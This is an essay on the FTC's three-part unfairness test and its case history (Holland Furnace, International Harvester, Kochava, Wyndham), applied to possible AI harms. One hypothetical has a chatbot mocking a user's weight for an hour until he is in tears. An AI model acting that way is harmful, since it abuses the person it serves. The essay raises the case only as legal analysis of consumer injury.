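# The Legal Test for Unfair Practices as a Standard for AI Harms

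## The three-part test and where it came from

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency responsible for consumer protection and competition, enforces it against most kinds of business. Congress named no products or technologies in the ban, so it applies to a company that offers a chatbot on the same terms as one that sells furnaces. That makes Section 5 an obvious candidate for dealing with harms from AI. Its reach depends largely on the meaning of "unfair", which Congress did not define until 1994.

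The unfairness test is in section 45(n) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Congress framed it as a limit on the FTC, which has no authority to call a practice unfair unless the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". The injury must also be one that is not "reasonably avoidable" by the consumers who suffer it, and the practice must not have "countervailing benefits" to consumers or competition that outweigh the harm.

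Substantial injury means harm that is neither trivial nor speculative, and a small loss to each of many people can qualify. An injury is reasonably avoidable if consumers had a real chance to anticipate it and avoid it without unreasonable expense or effort. Countervailing benefits are the practice's benefits to consumers or competition, such as lower prices or convenience. If any of the three conditions fails, the practice is not unfair under the test.

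### Deception and unfair competition

The same phrase of Section 5 also prohibits deception, meaning a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. J. Howard Beales, an economist who ran the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection in the early 2000s, treats deception as a subset of unfairness in which the FTC skips the usual step of weighing injury against benefits. A lie that matters to a purchase nearly always injures buyers, who can hardly avoid the injury when the seller has misled them about it, and lies rarely have benefits worth weighing.

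Beales recounts a 1984 case that shows the difference between deception and unfairness. International Harvester had not warned buyers that fuel could spurt from its tractors and explode. The FTC found no deception because accidents were so rare, at a rate below 0.001%, that the tractors were still fit for their purpose. The company therefore had no duty under deception law to mention the danger. But the FTC found the failure to warn unfair, because the injuries were substantial when they occurred, a warning would have cost very little, and owners had no other way to learn of the risk. The company would have won if the warning had been very expensive or if owners had had enough information to protect themselves.

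Section 5 also contains a separate ban on "unfair methods of competition", which belongs to antitrust law. According to Neil Averitt's *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement* (2024), the competition ban protects the range of options in the market, for instance against price-fixing or a harmful merger, while the ban on unfair practices protects people's freedom to choose among those options. This distinction is a handy rule of thumb, but it assumes that the law of unfair practices is about choice, and not everyone who has studied the law agrees.

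### The test on a simple case

Holland Furnace, of Holland, Michigan, sold warm-air furnaces door to door. It had about 475 branches and 5,000 field employees, and annual sales of at least $30 million. A hearing examiner in the FTC's *In the Matter of Holland Furnace Company* (1958) took more than 8,500 pages of testimony from 260 witnesses and found much the same sales method in city after city.

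A salesman, sometimes posing as a government or gas company inspector, offered a cleaning or a minor service. The company made nothing on these jobs but used them to find buyers for new furnaces, and it paid its salesmen on commission. The crew took the furnace apart, told the owner it was defective and would risk fire or asphyxiation if reassembled, and left it in pieces. Some owners had to sign a release from all liability before the crew would restore their heat. Many people bought new equipment when a repair would have cost far less.

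In *Holland Furnace Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1961), the Seventh Circuit upheld the FTC's order against the company. The judges quoted a former employee who had truthfully told a woman that nothing was wrong with her furnace. His instructor swore at him and told him to condemn it anyway, saying, "They don't know the difference."

Neither the FTC nor the court applied a three-part test, because none existed yet, and both condemned the lies and the coercion together. Applying the test now means setting aside the lies, which are deception, and examining the refusal to reassemble a furnace until its owner gives in.

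The injury was mostly the money that owners spent on furnaces they did not need, plus some time in a cold house. Across hundreds of branches, the sums were clearly not trivial.

Avoidability is harder to judge. Owners had let the crew in, and nearly all had signed a form allowing Holland to dismantle the furnace. The company relied on that form throughout the case. But the form also promised reassembly within 48 hours, which Holland often failed to do, and nobody who orders a cleaning expects to have to pay to get out of it. By the time the owners understood their choice, the furnace was already in pieces. A few did call in someone else, and their old furnaces went on working well. That does not defeat the claim, because the standard is *reasonable* avoidance. In the 1980 policy statement that introduced the three-part test, the FTC noted that people can in some sense avoid any injury by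 hiring experts or going to court, but that doing so may be too expensive to be practical.

The test counts only benefits that come from the challenged practice, which here is Holland's refusal to reassemble the furnaces. An honest inspection might save a life, since old furnaces do sometimes leak carbon monoxide, but Holland could have warned owners of every real defect and still reassembled every furnace. The refusal didn't help competition either, because rival manufacturers lost customers whose furnaces were sound. It is therefore unfair on all three counts, and the FTC later used these facts as its example of overt coercion.

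The answer would be different if the salesman had told the truth, reassembled the furnace, and still talked the owner into an expensive new model. The owner would have had a choice and perhaps made a poor one. The FTC wrote in 1980 that it does not bring cases "to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions".

Much of the 1958 decision concerns what Holland's managers knew about their salesmen. The FTC could leave most of that out under section 45(n), because the test doesn't require intent to harm.

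### From cigarettes to the 1994 statute

The test came out of a long argument over how much discretion the FTC should have. Congress gave it broad discretion at first. In 1914 it banned only "unfair methods of competition" and did not list them, because it thought any list would be incomplete and firms would find ways around it. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that the FTC could use this power to protect consumers only if there was evidence that a competitor had also been harmed. Congress responded in 1938 by adding a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Beales writes that for the next quarter of a century the FTC mostly ignored the word "or" and called the practices it objected to "unfair and deceptive".

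In 1964 it had to explain what "unfair" meant by itself. It was writing a rule on cigarette advertising and labelling, and it named three considerations:

- whether a practice offends public policy, as found in statutes, the common law or elsewhere;
- whether it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous";
- whether it causes substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses.

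Public policy was defined loosely, since a practice had only to fall within the "penumbra" of some established idea of unfairness. The FTC also did not settle whether one consideration was enough to make a practice unfair, or how to weigh the considerations against each other.

These criteria got their authority from a dispute about trading stamps, which shops gave out with purchases and customers redeemed for goods. Sperry & Hutchinson, the largest stamp company, had tried to suppress independent stamp exchanges, and the FTC ordered it to stop. In *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co* (1972), the agency argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that its power over unfair practices covered harm to consumers even when competition was not harmed. The Court agreed, likened the FTC to "a court of equity", and quoted the 1964 criteria in a footnote with apparent approval. The FTC still lost, because its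 original order had rested only on harm to competition and the Court would not uphold it on a ground that the agency had not given at the time.

The Court's entire discussion of the breadth of unfairness was therefore an aside, as the legal scholar Luke Herrine points out in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025). It is also the Supreme Court's only interpretation of the power over unfair practices.

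Beales and Herrine disagree about how the FTC used that aside. According to Beales, the FTC read the criteria as alternatives, so a practice could be unlawful because it was immoral or offended public policy, without anyone considering what consumers would lose from a ban. His example is a proposed rule that would have limited advertisers of over-the-counter medicines to the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels. The long record behind the proposal contained no inquiry into whether other wording hurt anyone, and the FTC rejected the rule in 1981. Herrine replies that the FTC never used the 1964 factors as a test, although many states did and still do.

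The fight in Congress was over television advertising to children. In 1978 the FTC, under its chairman Michael Pertschuk, had seventeen rules in progress. One proposed rule would have banned all television advertising aimed at children under eight. For older children, up to about eleven, it would have banned advertisements for sugary foods that cause tooth decay and required advertisers of other sugary foods to add disclosures or pay for counter-advertising.

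Accounts of this proposal vary. Beales describes an attempt to ban all advertising directed to children. Herrine, in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of FTC Unfairness Authority Conference Call with Luke Herrine* (2022), speaks of a possible ban on advertising sugary cereals. The three tiers, which come from Herrine's later article, are narrower than the first and broader than the second. The FTC had proposed them only as a starting point for comment.

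The *Washington Post* reacted by accusing the FTC of wanting to be a "national nanny", and the cereal, sugar, candy, toy and broadcasting industries campaigned against the children's advertising rule. In 1980 Congress briefly cut off the agency's funding, barred it from basing the children's rule on unfairness, and restricted its use of unfairness in new advertising rules. By June, members had introduced almost 150 bills against the FTC, and some powerful ones wanted to abolish its unfairness power.

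On December 17, 1980, Pertschuk and the four other commissioners sent two senators a letter now known as the Unfairness Policy Statement. In the letter, the FTC made consumer injury the main criterion for unfairness, sufficient on its own, and set out three conditions the injury must meet. The FTC dropped the "unethical or unscrupulous" criterion as largely duplicative and said it had never relied on that criterion alone.

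Public policy kept a smaller role, mostly as evidence of whether a practice really injures people. But the FTC allowed that a policy could be clear enough to settle the question of injury by itself, provided it was widely shared and came from formal sources such as statutes and judicial decisions. The FTC had once relied on such a policy, reasoning by analogy from the constitutional right to due process, when it acted against a mail-order firm that sued its customers in courts too far away for them to defend themselves.

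Congress ruled that out in 1994, when it reauthorized the FTC for the first time in fourteen years and wrote the three conditions into law. Under the U.S. Code, the agency may now treat established public policies "as evidence to be considered with all other evidence", but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for a finding of unfairness. If Congress had written "*the* primary basis", policy could still have been one of two main grounds, but "*a* primary basis" seems to rule that out too. The FTC could bring the mail-order case again today, but it would have to prove the injury.

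### Rescue or takeover

Beales describes the rise, fall and resurrection of a useful power. He argues that without a principled test, unfairness becomes whatever the current commissioners dislike, and he notes that Pertschuk had talked of using the unfairness authority against tax cheats and polluters. Weighing harms against benefits limits that discretion. One could argue that fast food or fast cars do more harm than good, but informed people choose them, and if anyone overrules that choice, it should be Congress.

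He also does not want the power to go unused. He criticizes the FTC of the 1990s for being so afraid to use its unfairness authority that it twisted deception theories to cover conduct whose real problem was the harm it caused.

Herrine (2021), in *The Folklore of Unfairness*, argues that this standard account gets both the law and the history wrong. He says the rules of the 1970s were popular, and the backlash came from businesses that had profits at stake and had recently learned to lobby together. Congress itself had been urging the FTC to act on children's advertising. In his account, the FTC, still under Pertschuk, wrote the 1980 statement to save its unfairness power.

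President Reagan's appointees later narrowed the test when they took over the FTC. They interpreted it through "consumer sovereignty", the idea that informed shoppers discipline sellers by taking their business elsewhere, so the FTC should step in only where something blocks an informed choice. Herrine quotes Timothy Muris as saying of the struggle that "my side won." Muris was one of the agency's critics in the 1970s and later its chairman.

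Some of this disagreement has little bearing on the law. Whether parents liked the children's rule and who paid for the campaign against it do not help define "reasonably avoidable." Herrine's separate legal claim is more important, and he is right about the text. Section 45(n) does not mention market failure or informed choice, and it does not require measuring benefits by what people would pay for them.

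Herrine's argument is weaker where he blames the narrow reading on the people who arrived after 1980. The commissioners who signed the policy statement wrote that they normally "expect the marketplace to be self-correcting", and that most of their unfairness cases concern sellers who obstruct consumers' decisions. Herrine concedes that such language encourages the reading he opposes. He also notes that Averitt, who had worked on the statement, already argued in 1981 that it stood for consumer sovereignty. So the idea was there from the start, and the new leadership used it to justify doing much less. But when Congress enacted the three conditions in 1994, it left the commissioners' remarks about markets out of the statute.

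Both men agree that the FTC must bring evidence of injury and evidence that stepping in will not make matters worse. They disagree about how to read the test's conditions. An injury might count as unavoidable only when the seller has misled or cornered the buyer, as Holland did, or it might also count when the buyer is in a weak position for other reasons and the seller takes advantage of it. Courts have the last word, but by Herrine's account they have mostly deferred to the FTC, leaving the answer to whoever runs the agency.

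The children's advertising rule would still be a hard case under the modern test. Tooth decay is a real injury, and the FTC argued in 1978 that young children do not understand that commercials are meant to sell them something. On a reading like Beales's, the natural reply is that parents do the buying and can refuse. On a reading like Herrine's, the FTC would have to examine how well parents manage to refuse in practice when advertisers appeal directly to their children. Under either reading, it would also have to weigh what families would lose if advertisers stopped paying for children's programmes.

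## Which harms count as substantial injury

Section 45(n) does not define "substantial injury", so the bar on trivial and speculative harm comes from the 1980 policy statement. In a footnote, the FTC added that an injury can also be substantial if it "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". These rules limit how small or uncertain an injury can be but leave the kind of injury more open. The kind of injury is often the difficulty with AI products, since a chatbot can expose or upset a person without costing them money.

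### From money to reputation

Financial harm is the easiest to classify as substantial injury, and the FTC wrote in 1980 that most substantial injuries are monetary. Its examples were Holland Furnace's customers and people who bought defective goods on credit but still had to pay the lender in full. Harm to health and safety also counts, and a risk of it can be enough. The FTC's example was Philip Morris, which had given away sample razor blades in a way that let small children get them. The company settled in 1973.

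The 1980 statement does not cover lost time and barely covers private facts. The best guide to both is *Painting the Privacy Landscape* (Ohlhausen, 2017), a speech in which Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting chairman, sorted the agency's privacy and data security cases by type of injury. She put lost time under financial injury, because victims of a data breach can spend many hours reporting identity theft and repairing the damage. She also counted the loss of a useful product as financial injury. For example, buyers of TRENDnet's security cameras could not safely use them until the company fixed a flaw that let strangers watch the video.

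Exposure of private facts appears in several of Ohlhausen's categories, depending on its consequences. Accusearch sold people's telephone records, and stalkers and abusive former spouses used them to harass their targets, so she counted that case under health and safety. In other cases the intrusion itself was the injury. Aaron's, a rent-to-own chain, settled charges that it had helped its franchisees put software on rental computers that could photograph customers in their homes through the webcam. Most people would call that an injury even if the customers lost no money.

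Damage to reputation ranks lowest among Ohlhausen's categories of injury. She said the FTC had never brought an unfairness case on that ground alone. When Eli Lilly disclosed the email addresses of more than six hundred people who used Prozac, an antidepressant, the FTC charged the company with deception rather than unfairness.

She warned that some of these injuries would not be enough for liability by themselves. Her list also comes from cases the FTC chose to bring, most of which settled, so it is better evidence of what the agency believes than of what a judge would accept.

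### Why distress usually fails

Emotional harm ranks below all of these. In 1980 the FTC wrote that emotional impact and "other more subjective types of harm" will "not ordinarily make a practice unfair". For example, it promised not to ban an advertisement merely because it offends some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. The promise was partly meant to reassure advertisers, who had raised that possibility in comments to Congress during the fight over children's advertising.

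The rule has better justifications. How much a remark hurts depends on the listener as well as the speaker, so a company can't easily predict which of its practices will cause distress. Distress is also hard to weigh against benefits, which the third part of the test requires. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) makes a similar objection to the idea that targeted advertising is unfair because it can upset people. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, argued that almost any advertisement could trigger somebody's trauma, so any line the FTC drew would be "arbitrary or highly politicized".

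Another footnote in the 1980 statement contains an exception. Emotional effects "might possibly be considered" in an extreme case "where tangible injury could be clearly demonstrated". For comparison, the FTC cited the federal law that bans debt collectors from making harassing late-night calls.

Taken literally, this exception is odd, because a clear and large enough tangible injury qualifies without the distress. The exception is useful only where the tangible injury is too slight to qualify by itself, such as a few nights of lost sleep, but helps prove that the distress is real and serious.

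Congress put neither the rule nor the exception into the 1994 statute, but a Senate committee report on the bill was stricter than the FTC had been. Courts have disagreed about how much that matters. In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit suspended an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory that the agency had accused of poor data security. According to WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Grants Stay of FTC Order Against LabMD*, the judges doubted that section 45(n) covers intangible harms like those the FTC had found. They cited the committee's remark that emotional and subjective harms "alone are not intended to make an injury unfair". The court struck down the order in 2018 on another ground, without resolving the question.

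A federal judge in Idaho considered the same history in 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion. He treated the committee's remarks as generalizations and pointed out that Congress could easily have limited the statute to tangible harm. His reading better fits the text of the statute, which says only "injury". But his case was about privacy, and he did not hold that distress alone would be enough.

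### Vizio and the television that kept records

The boundary of substantial injury has moved most on privacy. In 2017 the FTC and New Jersey accused Vizio of recording what people watched on its televisions and selling the information without their knowledge or consent. Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million (Sovern, *What the Vizio Case May Portend About FTC Privacy Enforcement*).

The FTC brought a deception count and an unfairness count. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Concurring Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, fully supported the deception count. People do not expect a television to transmit information about them, and some would have bought a different one or changed the settings if they had known.

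Ohlhausen was uneasy about the second. The FTC had long treated financial and health records, Social Security numbers, information about children, and precise location as sensitive, but it had never before alleged in a complaint that a household's viewing habits were sensitive too. She allowed that there might be good policy reasons to treat them that way, since Congress had protected some viewing records in a 1984 law on cable television. But public policy cannot be a primary basis for finding a practice unfair, so the FTC still had to show a substantial injury. She thought it needed to study more rigorously what counts as substantial injury when personal information is involved.

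Her objection is fair. A viewing history can reveal a person's religion or sexuality, but many households' histories will reveal little that is sensitive. The FTC could have won on deception without resolving her objection, because Vizio dealt directly with its customers and had not told them it was collecting their viewing histories. A deception claim is harder to bring against a company that consumers have never dealt with, such as Kochava.

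### Kochava

The data broker Kochava acquired location records that phone apps had collected, and sold access to them. The records showed where each phone had been about every fifteen minutes over the previous week. Each record included an advertising identifier, a string of characters that stays with a phone unless the owner resets it. Using a free sample, the FTC tracked one phone to a women's reproductive health clinic and to the home where it was at night.

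When the FTC sued in August 2022, it argued that these sales injured consumers in two ways. The first was the harm that might follow from exposure, since a buyer could identify people who had visited a clinic or a church and then stigmatize them, discriminate against them or attack them. The second was the exposure itself. On this theory, people are injured when a stranger can buy a record of their movements, even if the stranger never uses it.

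The two theories require different evidence. If the injury is harm that follows from exposure, the FTC has to show that somebody is likely to misuse the data. If the injury is the exposure itself, it is complete once the private facts are disclosed, and the argument is about how serious the disclosure is.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* of May 2023 accepted both theories in principle but dismissed the complaint. The FTC had alleged only that follow-on harm "could" happen, which is less than the statute requires. On exposure, Judge B. Lynn Winmill reasoned that "injury" in law means the invasion of a legally protected interest. Privacy is such an interest, protected by tort law, statutes on health records and children's data, and the Fourth Amendment, so an invasion of privacy can be an injury under section 45(n).

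Winmill did not think the alleged privacy injury was substantial. The phone location data revealed private facts only by inference, and inferences can be wrong. Someone who visits a cancer clinic twice in a week may be a patient, but may also be a patient's friend, a pharmacist or a seller of medical equipment. Much of the same information was also lawfully available to anyone who watched the street or looked up property records. And the FTC had not even roughly estimated how many people's privacy had suffered. If nobody ever connected a phone's movements to its owner, Winmill wrote, the owner had suffered no privacy injury. He was "somewhat skeptical" that the FTC could fix this part of its case.

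The FTC's amended complaint of June 2023 covered much more of what Kochava sold:

- profiles of more than 300 million people, with up to 300 data points each, which could include name, address, ethnicity, income and number of children;
- records of what people did in more than 275,000 apps, including a Muslim prayer app, an LGBTQ+ dating app and apps for people with cancer;
- ready-made lists, such as expectant parents or people with a particular political affiliation.

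The FTC also alleged that the location data was precise enough to show which room of a building someone was in, and that Kochava often supplied it with names and home addresses. The agency added real examples of people who were harmed because companies disclosed similar data.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), Winmill let the case proceed on both theories of injury because most of his earlier objections no longer applied. Kochava was now allegedly drawing the inferences itself, and they were more reliable, since daily use of an app for managing cancer treatment "leaves little to the imagination". No one could assemble such profiles by watching a street, and the practice allegedly affected millions of people. Kochava objected that none of the examples of harm involved its own data, but Winmill replied that harm from similar sales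 helped show that harm from Kochava's sales was likely. Kochava also denied that customers could buy all these products and link them together, a dispute Winmill left for later.

Winmill applied the same law in both rulings and reached a different result because of the new facts. He never held that a week of location records, without names or profiles, is a substantial injury, which limits what the second ruling establishes.

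Winmill's reasoning about exposure also has a weak point. He finds the injury by looking at what other laws protect, which comes close to making public policy the basis for unfairness. Yet he rejected Kochava's argument that the FTC must point to some other law or policy that the sales violated, because section 45(n) contains no such requirement. The two positions can be reconciled if other laws only establish that privacy is something a person can lose, and the facts of each case must then show that the loss was substantial. Winmill took roughly this approach, but it leaves much to a judge's sense of what is serious, and a judge who shared Ohlhausen's worry about Vizio might have wanted more.

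The FTC added a Kochava subsidiary to the complaint in July 2024, and MediaPost's *Kochava Must Face FTC Privacy Charges, Judge Confirms* reported that Winmill again refused to dismiss the case. AdExchanger's *The FTC Bars Kochava From Selling Sensitive Data Without Consent* quoted Kochava as still insisting that the suit was about "hypothetical privacy violations", but the company settled in May 2026, so no higher court will review Winmill's rulings.

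The *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2026) ended the case on June 25. Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and both sides gave up the right to appeal. The main ban covers location data tied to sensitive places such as medical facilities, places of worship, schools and shelters for survivors of domestic violence. Kochava may still use such data to provide a service a consumer has directly requested and expressly agreed to.

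Winmill decided only that the FTC's allegations, if true, could plausibly amount to substantial injury, and because the case settled, the FTC never had to prove them. Some accounts overstate this outcome. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, for example, treats the court as having found that selling this kind of information is a substantial injury.

Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, called the preliminary ruling an "important marker" because the FTC had settled the vast majority of its privacy and data security cases, leaving few court rulings. Holyoak, a Republican commissioner, agreed that revealing people's visits to political, medical and religious places is likely to injure them substantially. Ferguson, another Republican, wrote later that year that selling precise location data linked to an individual "poses an obvious risk of substantial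 injury". Little disagreement remains within the agency about this kind of data.

The FTC's current leadership is more doubtful about privacy in general. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the agency's consumer protection bureau, said in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product, less important to buyers than price or function. He cited economists who find that people will give up personal information for small sums. In February 2026, the FTC held a workshop on how to measure the injuries and benefits of data practices.

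Such findings are useful when people understand the trade they are making, but much less so for a broker like Kochava, which most phone owners had never heard of. The FTC also hasn't required injury to be measured before it brings a case. Kelley Drye's *FTC's "Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits" Workshop* (2026) points to recent data security cases in which the agency relied on unfairness even though it could not precisely quantify the injury.

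### Private lawsuits and TransUnion

Companies that dispute a privacy injury often borrow arguments from the law on who may sue in federal court. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, after comparing little more than first and last names. The Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff must have suffered a "concrete" harm, even if a company has broken a law that gives people the right to sue. A harm is concrete if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognized, such as financial loss or physical injury, as well as damage to reputation or the disclosure of private information.

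The people whose flagged reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages, since their situation resembled defamation. Most of the class could not, because TransUnion had kept their flags in its own files. The Court's majority compared an unseen flag to an insulting letter that its writer never sends.

This rule does not bind the FTC. It comes from Article III of the Constitution, which stops private plaintiffs from suing in federal court over violations that did not injure them. The FTC's job is to enforce the law, and Congress authorized it to seek an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is violating Section 5, without being a victim or producing one. It must still prove substantial injury to consumers, but that requirement comes from the statute, which also covers injury that is only likely.

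The case still affects the argument because the two questions are so similar. A judge deciding whether a loss of privacy is a real injury will naturally look at how other judges have answered in private suits. Winmill did so in 2023, citing Ninth Circuit rulings that unwanted telemarketing calls, secret tracking of web browsing and facial recognition can all cause concrete injury.

Companies can cite recent private cases in reply. In July 2026 a federal court in California refused to let people sue an advertising company as a class because each person would have to show a concrete privacy injury separately (Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026)). Another California court dismissed a suit over tracking on a hotel website because the plaintiff had not alleged a concrete injury (Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses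 Amended Complaint in Hotel Website Wiretapping Suit* (2026)). The result can be different when the data is more revealing, and one court allowed a private plaintiff to sue Kochava over the alleged secret collection of data on location, sexual orientation and medical conditions (JD Supra's *Digital Data Broker Stuck in Class*).

The FTC could still have won on the same facts that defeated private plaintiffs. The class in the advertising case failed because its members' injuries might differ, but the FTC can add up the injuries to everyone affected without proving each one. If it becomes harder for individuals to sue, enforcement will depend more on whether the FTC brings cases.

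### Three AI examples

If an AI company left a server open for a month, letting anyone read its users' chatbot conversations together with their names, this would probably be a substantial injury. People tell chatbots explicitly about their diagnoses, debts and affairs, so a reader wouldn't have to infer these details, and no one could lawfully learn them by observing people in public. Ohlhausen thought health and financial details were well established as sensitive information. She also noted that the FTC had advised companies to get people's consent before collecting and sharing the content of their communications. If thieves used the details to open bank accounts, the FTC could also count the victims' lost money and time as injury.

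The case is much weaker if the conversations have no names attached and their contents don't identify anyone. On Winmill's reasoning, people lose no privacy if nobody can identify them. A leak of anonymous requests for pasta recipes would be trivial, however many there were. If the company is in the Eleventh Circuit, it could also revive that court's doubts about intangible harm, since LabMD was another case about careless security.

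If a model correctly infers from a user's questions and typing errors that she has Parkinson's disease, and the company does nothing with the conclusion, there is no substantial injury. Nobody else has learned anything, and her position is like that of the people whose false flags stayed in TransUnion's files, except that the conclusion about her is true. Ferguson would go further and say that a company may draw any conclusion from data it obtained lawfully. He compared this to a private investigator who sees someone enter a hospital and concludes that the person is ill.

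The answer changes if the company sells the conclusion to an insurer, with her name and without her consent. That sale exposes a medical fact and should count as substantial injury. Ferguson would treat a conclusion drawn from personal data like the data itself and require adequate consent to sell either, so his view does not protect the company. The model's accuracy also counts against the company. In 2023 Winmill discounted Kochava's data partly because inferences about illness are often unreliable, and a company that advertises reliable inferences cannot easily make that argument about its own.

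A wrong guess is harder to count as substantial injury. If the insurer receives a prediction from the model that a healthy woman has Parkinson's, the prediction reveals no private fact about her. Unless she can show that she paid more for insurance or lost her cover, the injury is only to her reputation. When Ohlhausen reviewed the FTC's cases, the agency had never treated reputational injury as enough by itself.

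In the last example, a chatbot mocks a man's weight for an hour in a private conversation, until he is in tears. He is humiliated but loses no money. The FTC has said that this kind of emotional harm would not ordinarily count as substantial injury, so the example most likely fails this part of the test. That probably wouldn't change even if the same thing happened to ten thousand other users. Small harms can add up to a substantial one, but the FTC would first have to persuade a court that this kind of harm counts.

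The chatbot's humiliation of the man could count as substantial injury if it had consequences beyond his feelings. If he stops eating and ends up in hospital, the injury is to his health, and distress is only the cause. If the chatbot posts the conversation where his colleagues can read it, the case becomes one about exposure. Between these cases and pure distress are users who lose sleep or miss work after weeks of abuse from a product they had come to rely on. They are the best candidates for the 1980 exception because they have some tangible injury and a great deal of distress, much like people whom debt collectors telephone at night.

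## When a risk of harm is enough

The FTC can act before anyone is hurt, because under section 45(n) a practice can be unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury. Any attempt to stop a dangerous AI product before its first accident would depend on the word "likely", which Congress did not define. In 1980 the FTC had written of a "significant risk of concrete harm", which sounds like a lower bar, and judges have disagreed about whether it means the same thing as "likely to cause".

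For a long time the difference hardly mattered, because the FTC mostly sued over injuries that had already happened. The FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) acknowledged this and added in a footnote that the agency could also act on likely injury, "although this is not the usual practice". Three decades later the agency relied on the same opinion to argue that even a very small risk can be enough.

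### International Harvester's tractors

The FTC cleared the tractor maker International Harvester of deception but held it liable for an unfair failure to warn. The company had put the fuel tank just above and behind the engine. In ordinary use the engine could heat the gasoline until it began to boil, and if the operator then loosened the cap, the sudden drop in pressure could send fuel shooting out. In one of the company's own tests, the jet rose twenty feet and the tank lost seven gallons. A spark from the generator or a hot exhaust could ignite the fuel, and one witness recalled being "one ball of fire."

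The company made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors after 1939. The FTC had evidence of more than ninety of these geysers. Twelve of them badly burned someone, and one of those people died. Other accidents probably went unrecorded, but the known injuries came to fewer than one per 100,000 tractors over more than forty years.

The FTC held that very severe harm to a small number of people can be substantial. The company's silence benefited consumers only by sparing them whatever a warning would have added to prices. When Harvester finally warned people properly, in 1980, it wrote to 630,000 customers, offered them a safer cap and spent about $2.8 million, or roughly $4.40 a customer. The FTC had "no doubt" that the comparison favored a warning. It declined to put a dollar value on a life or a burn, and said it would give consumers the benefit of the doubt where safety was at stake, though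 it would not make a company spend millions to prevent a "bruised elbow".

This comparison is imprecise because the twelve people suffered their burns over several decades, while a letter sent in 1980 could prevent only later accidents, on an ageing stock of tractors that Harvester no longer made. The argument is much stronger for 1963, when another sentence or two in the manuals would have cost almost nothing. By then, the FTC's administrative law judge found, the company knew enough to owe its customers a warning. That year it added to the manuals for new tractors an instruction not to open the cap while the engine was hot, but it did not mention geysers or change the manuals for older models.

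The missing explanation also affected whether farmers could reasonably have avoided the burns. Leaving the cap alone would have prevented them, but the FTC held that people must understand why a precaution is necessary as well as what it is. One farmer testified that he used to loosen the cap several times a day because he disliked the hissing, and that for a long time only a puff of air came out.

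A serious burn was extremely unlikely for the owner of any one tractor but close to certain across the whole fleet. If accidents struck tractors independently at the rate the FTC observed, the chance that 1.3 million of them would never burn anyone was about six in a million. The case is therefore good authority that a tiny risk to each customer can add up to a substantial injury, but much weaker authority for acting on a risk that will probably never hurt anybody.

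Commissioner Patricia Bailey agreed that the failure to warn was unfair but objected to the majority using accident rates to reject the deception charge. She thought the FTC should ask whether a seller could foresee the conditions for an accident. She pointed out that if Harvester had kept silent until 130 farmers were dead or disfigured, the rate would still have been only 0.01%. The majority replied that everyone is "at risk" of everything all the time, so a risk with no probability cannot produce a usable rule. For a product with no track record, the majority would estimate the probability from the best indirect evidence available.

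The majority's logic is sound, but it was easy to apply to a product with a forty-year history of accidents. Bailey's approach is more practical for a new product, whose maker may know exactly how an accident could happen but have no idea how often it will.

### Wyndham and the price of better security

The FTC began suing companies over careless data security in 2005, and nearly all of them settled. Wyndham, a hotel company, fought the suit against it. Hackers had broken into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham's security had basic failings. The company let its hotels store card numbers in readable text, and at one hotel the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", after the firm that had developed the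 system.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case go ahead. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The court saw no reason for such a rule. A company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else did more to cause it, and Wyndham could hardly have been surprised by the second and third attacks. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets over banana peels, and the court answered that a supermarket where 619,000 customers fell should not expect immunity.

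Wyndham also argued that it never had fair notice of which security measures the law required. In rejecting this defense, the Third Circuit gave the clearest judicial account of how to treat risk under section 45(n). The court wrote that the statute calls for a cost-benefit analysis, and that the relevant factors include "the probability and expected size of reasonably unavoidable harms to consumers" at a given level of security. A court weighs these against what stronger security would cost consumers. The judges admitted that this test is far from precise and that some cases will be close. But a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The FTC had accused Wyndham of having no firewall at all at critical points. The agency had also published a guide in 2007 that advised against many of the practices in its complaint.

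Wyndham's own argument had made this defense harder. When a court is going to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law, companies can demand quite exact notice of that interpretation. But Wyndham had insisted that the FTC had issued nothing on cybersecurity that deserved deference. The court accepted this, interpreted the statute itself, and asked only whether the statute gave enough warning.

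The judges in the Wyndham case noted that conduct can be unfair under section 45(n) before anyone is injured. They did not need to say how probable the injury must be, because the FTC alleged that the fraud had already happened. They also did not decide whether Wyndham's security failed the cost-benefit analysis, and the company settled later that year.

### LabMD and the meaning of "likely"

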